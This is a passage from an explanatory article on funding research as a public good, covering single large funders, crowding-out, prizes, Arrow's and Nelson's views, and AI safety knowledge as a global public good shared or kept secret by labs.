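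A large funder can solve the problem without an agreement. If one funder made all ten grants, the study would be worth 20 to it, so it would pay 5. *r and d is a huge externality* similarly notes that a large economy such as the United States captures much of the value of its own research. But relying on one funder lets its beliefs decide what gets studied. A large funder with a credence of 0.9 would value the study at zero, even with ten grants to make. It might neglect research that would be worth 2 to each of many smaller funders, unless it also counted their gains.

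One donor's money does not necessarily displace everyone else's. In studies of American public radio cited in the encyclopedia, each extra dollar from the government reduced private donations by only 12 to 19 cents. Listeners also pledged more when they heard that someone else had made a large donation. Research funders may behave differently, since foundations follow one another's giving more closely than radio listeners do.

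Research groups can also pay for public work by selling private services. Shipowners paid for many British lighthouses through dues collected in port, where ships could not avoid paying. A strategy group might charge companies for confidential advice and publish its general research for free. This would bring in income, but it would also give the group a reason to study what its clients want to know.

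Prizes reward researchers without charging readers. Arrow thought an ideal system would completely separate the reward for a discovery from any charge for using it, and he suggested tying part of a research contract's payment to success. In a comment published with Arrow's paper, C. J. Hitch described contests the US Army Air Corps once held for new aircraft. Companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the winner got a production contract. As costs grew, the Air Force began choosing from drawings and paying for development, which favoured companies that made optimistic promises.

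Most research grants resemble the later system, because funders choose proposals before anyone has done the work. A prize for finished strategy research would avoid that problem, but small non-profits might not be able to afford the risk of losing. The judges would also need to recognise good advice, and they may not know for years whether a recommendation about AI was right. Prizes would suit forecasts and technical tests better, since judges could check them against results.

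Arrow's main recommendation was that governments and other nonprofit bodies should pay for research, including through institutes with several kinds of funder. He acknowledged that it is hard to calculate how much to spend. He also saw that researchers who get paid whatever they find may have little reason to be efficient, though he thought the prospect of future contracts would help.

Nelson's 1959 paper argued that universities and public laboratories are usually better places for basic research than companies because they are more likely to publish everything. He still held this view in 2006, but he had come to think it too simple to explain universities only as a remedy for market failures, because they also have their own traditions and scientific communities. He also admitted he had been wrong to assume that nobody could patent basic findings. Some patent holders had since used their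 rights to keep competing researchers out. A public institute should therefore decide, before the research begins, who may use its findings.

### AI safety knowledge as a global public good

Researchers and diplomats increasingly apply this idea to AI safety. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask whether it helps with the problems advanced AI poses, and look for lessons in climate policy, nuclear safety and global health. The paper's contributors come from both sides of the main political divide, with members from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI. Gardels uses the same phrase in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* about a meeting in Venice of Chinese and Western AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Agreement on the phrase may make cooperation easier, though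 it doesn't settle who should pay.

The phrase "public good" can refer to safety itself, such as protection from an AI system that escapes human control, or to knowledge of how to achieve it. A single good study can inform every lab, so one willing government or foundation can provide the knowledge for the whole world. Safety may require every lab to act on that knowledge, since one careless lab could endanger everyone. Paying for research is therefore the easier problem, and funding it does not guarantee that labs will follow its recommendations.

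Britain's support for the *International AI Safety Report*, which anyone can read, shows that one government may be willing to pay for a large share of the knowledge. The arrangement depends on Britain continuing to pay, and Britain could reasonably decide to let somebody else take over.

Not all safety knowledge is public, though. A lab may keep a finding private because publishing it would help competitors, help someone build a weapon, or speed up a race. Arrow noted that secrecy is usually incomplete, since employees change jobs and using a discovery tends to reveal part of it. But a lab can keep others from checking or using a result for long enough to matter, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's report showed.

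Secrecy can also lead labs to duplicate work. Suppose a test for dangerous behaviour costs 1.5 to develop and is worth 2 to each of ten labs. If the labs keep their work private, each will develop its own test, at a total cost of 15 instead of 1.5. If they publish, one test is enough, but each lab has a reason to wait for another to develop it. An institute funded by all ten labs could avoid both problems, at a cost of 0.15 per lab.

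The institute could share findings that are too dangerous to publish only with labs and government agencies that can protect them and use them to reduce the danger. These findings would then be what economists call a club good, which many can share but from which a group can exclude others. Exclusion makes free-riding easier to prevent because the institute can require its members to pay. But a country or small lab that can't afford the fee may need the information to prevent an accident that would harm everyone. The institute should therefore decide access by what a member could do with a finding and collect the money separately.
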